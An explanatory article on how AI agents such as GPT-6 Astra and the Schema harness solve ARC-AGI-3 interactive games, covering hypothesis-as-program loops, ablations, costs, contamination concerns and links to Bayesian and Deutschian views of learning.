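GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Models that understood a game generally played it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. However, the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

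GPT-6 Astra kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in an algebraic shorthand that it devised during play. In a version of the test that let it run code, it also wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw.

Some of the rise in scores may come from training on similar games. GPT-6 Astra's training data run to April 2026 and Claude Opus 5's to May, after 25 of the games had become public. The table's scores through September come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private, but those share a format with the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on millions of generated puzzles of the same kind, and its designers believe that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with their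 two earlier tests. However, an older model also reached 99 percent on the public games after researchers changed the software around it.

### Schema writes the rules as a program

A team at Impossible Research, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon released the software Schema in July 2026. It gives a language model a workspace and some tools without changing the model's weights. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of four operations.

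First, the model writes its current idea of the game as a program that takes the present screen, an action and some remembered information, and predicts the next screen, including whether the level will end. Second, the software replays the whole recorded history through the program and lists every wrong prediction. Third, the model chooses a target, such as winning or reaching a spot where it can test an uncertain rule, and a search procedure looks for a route to it inside the program. Fourth, the software carries out the plan one action at a time and cancels the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

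In one game, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. The model's program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue when it touched a marker. In a replay of the 139 recorded steps, the program predicted 138 correctly. After the model added a rule for the marker, the program predicted all 139 correctly. A search through 795 distinct situations, which used no real actions, then found a way to finish the level in 15 steps.

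The July announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported a score of 98.98 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, the more capable Claude Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the better result counted. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, object that this rule can only raise a score. The September paper avoided this problem by using Fable 5 alone, which finished all 183 levels in 57 percent of the actions people needed and scored 99.2 percent, compared with 58.7 percent in Anthropic's ordinary coding software. Fable 5's training data end in January 2026, and the full set of games was released in March, so practice on them is unlikely to explain much of the score, although a few had been public since a preview in July 2025.

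To find out which operations mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time on the ten longest games, using Opus 4.8.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the history | 62.3% |
| Without search inside the program | 59.2% |
| With notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without canceling plans after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from ignoring failed predictions. Without the last operation, the agent took 58 percent of its actions after a prediction had already failed within the same plan. In one case, it assumed it could reuse a refueling station, continued for 42 actions after the first sign of error and ran out of energy. Planning mattered even when the rules were right. On one level, the agent's program predicted all 252 recorded steps correctly, but the agent took 233 actions to finish without search and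 65 with it.

Software that works on known games may fail on others. The Decoder reports that with a hand-made setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues therefore tried Schema with GPT-6 Astra on two tests that appeared after that model's training data ended. In DiG-bench, the player has to find hidden rules behind short strings of symbols. At medium effort, the model won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives with Schema, compared with 11 games and 96 lives without it.

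The other test, MazeBench, is a world of 256 rooms containing 100 gems. In 36 hours, Schema collected 33 gems, slightly more than the median of 29 among the top 50 human players. In one icy room, it learned that the player slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it applied the rule in a different maze, where it planned a route of 38 actions that went exactly as predicted. This is better evidence of flexible goal pursuit over long periods than the short ARC games, although Schema didn't collect two thirds of the gems.

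### One hypothesis or many

Schema resembles the Bayesian recipe in several ways. Like AIXI, it uses programs as hypotheses and plans inside its model. Each program has to account for the whole history. For deterministic programs, this check has the same effect as Bayes' rule, as it does in AIXI's formula.

The agent doesn't keep a weighted set of programs. It revises one main program and attaches no probability to it. It may write down alternatives and design an experiment to separate them, as it did in DiG-bench, but the language model chooses these informally. Lehmann and colleagues state that their agent, Tycho, assigns no priors or likelihoods to its programs. These agents are closer to Deutsch's conjecture and criticism. The language model generates the guesses, which Deutsch says Bayes' rule cannot supply. A Bayesian might answer that the model's training acts as the prior, because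 it determines which programs the model generates first.

An agent that keeps only one hypothesis can, in principle, make many more wrong predictions than one that keeps several. Suppose 1,000 equally plausible programs fit everything so far, and one of them is the true one. An agent that follows one program until it fails and then moves on to the next could make 999 wrong predictions. An agent that predicts whatever most of the remaining programs predict would make at most nine, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Schema does well with one program because the language model usually needs far fewer than 999 guesses, and because a wrong prediction in these games seldom wastes more than a few actions.

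Systems with explicit probabilities have not done better so far. OPINE-World uses Bayesian statistics to decide which kinds of object to investigate, and scored 78.4 percent on the public games with Opus 4.8. With the same model, Schema scored 86.1 percent and Tycho 88.5 percent, though the systems differ in many other respects. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a program with no neural network on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of static puzzles. The program searches for short rules and keeps an approximate Bayesian distribution over them. It used only 30 seconds of computation per puzzle and solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation puzzles, while the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25 percent on the private set.

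Checking hypotheses against the record seems to be more common than weighing them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three systems that scored at least 99 percent on the public games, and all three check their hypotheses this way. One also asks the model to keep simplifying its program, a rough substitute for the universal prior's preference for short programs. But the method works well only with a capable underlying model. DreamTeam, an earlier system that also built a working model of each game, scored 38.1 percent in May.

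Hypotheses can also be written in ordinary language rather than as programs. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks at the game directly, reasons in free-form language and has a complete visual memory. It keeps its account of the game in ordinary notes. Its instructions still require it to revise that account as evidence comes in, to state what it expects before each move and to describe what changed afterwards.

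More accurate predictions did not always lead to better play either, much as in the training experiments with mismatched observations. A program can predict every movement on the screen without identifying what wins the game. Lehmann and colleagues compared several ways of maintaining a model of the game with Opus 4.8. When the software ordered a repair after every wrong prediction, the programs reproduced past observations much more accurately, but the agent scored 83.1 percent, compared with 88.5 percent when it decided for itself whether to ask for a model.

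By late 2026 the choice of method hardly affected the score. Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-6.2 and the newest Claude models, and every version, including the one without a separate program, averaged at least 98.7 percent on the public games. The GPT-6.2 models still used somewhat fewer actions when they had working programs. GPT-6.2 Sol scored perfectly on all 25 games for about $31. Less than four months earlier, Opus 5 had cost $2,986. The strongest models may now do internally much of what Schema did for weaker ones, but a high score does not show whether they weigh several hypotheses or revise a single one.

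### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not regard its results as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, closed and deterministic. Explicit Bayesian weights on hypotheses should help more when outcomes are random. Suppose a button works 70 percent of the time. Schema's replay would keep reporting errors for a program in which the button always works, while a program that had memorized every past press would pass. To recognize the correct rule, the agent needs the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is how probable the whole record is under that hypothesis. Explicit weights should also help more where mistakes do more harm, because an agent with a single hypothesis has no estimate of the chance that it is wrong.

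The goal is only partly unstated. The agent knows that it is playing a game and should try to win, and VISTA's instructions even include using as few actions as possible. The agent has to discover the condition for winning, and the game confirms a correct guess by moving to the next level. AIXI is in a similar position when it has to learn which events bring reward. A house-sitter who saves the food in the freezer gets no such confirmation. A game also doesn't require its player to balance competing needs, as an animal must when it is both hungry and frightened.

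The designers limited the current games' rules to basic concepts that people already have, so an agent can succeed by combining familiar ideas. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. That comes closer to what Deutsch considers the hard part of intelligence.

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a harder test of long tasks. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A client describes what the work should achieve, so the index tests unstated goals only where that description leaves something out. It also does not show how an agent reached its result.

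In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the games but succeeded on about 21 percent of the projects. The projects differ from the games in length, required skills and how people judge success, so goals alone cannot explain the gap. But a freelancer also has to decide when the work is good enough to hand in, a decision the games don't require because they show when a level is complete.
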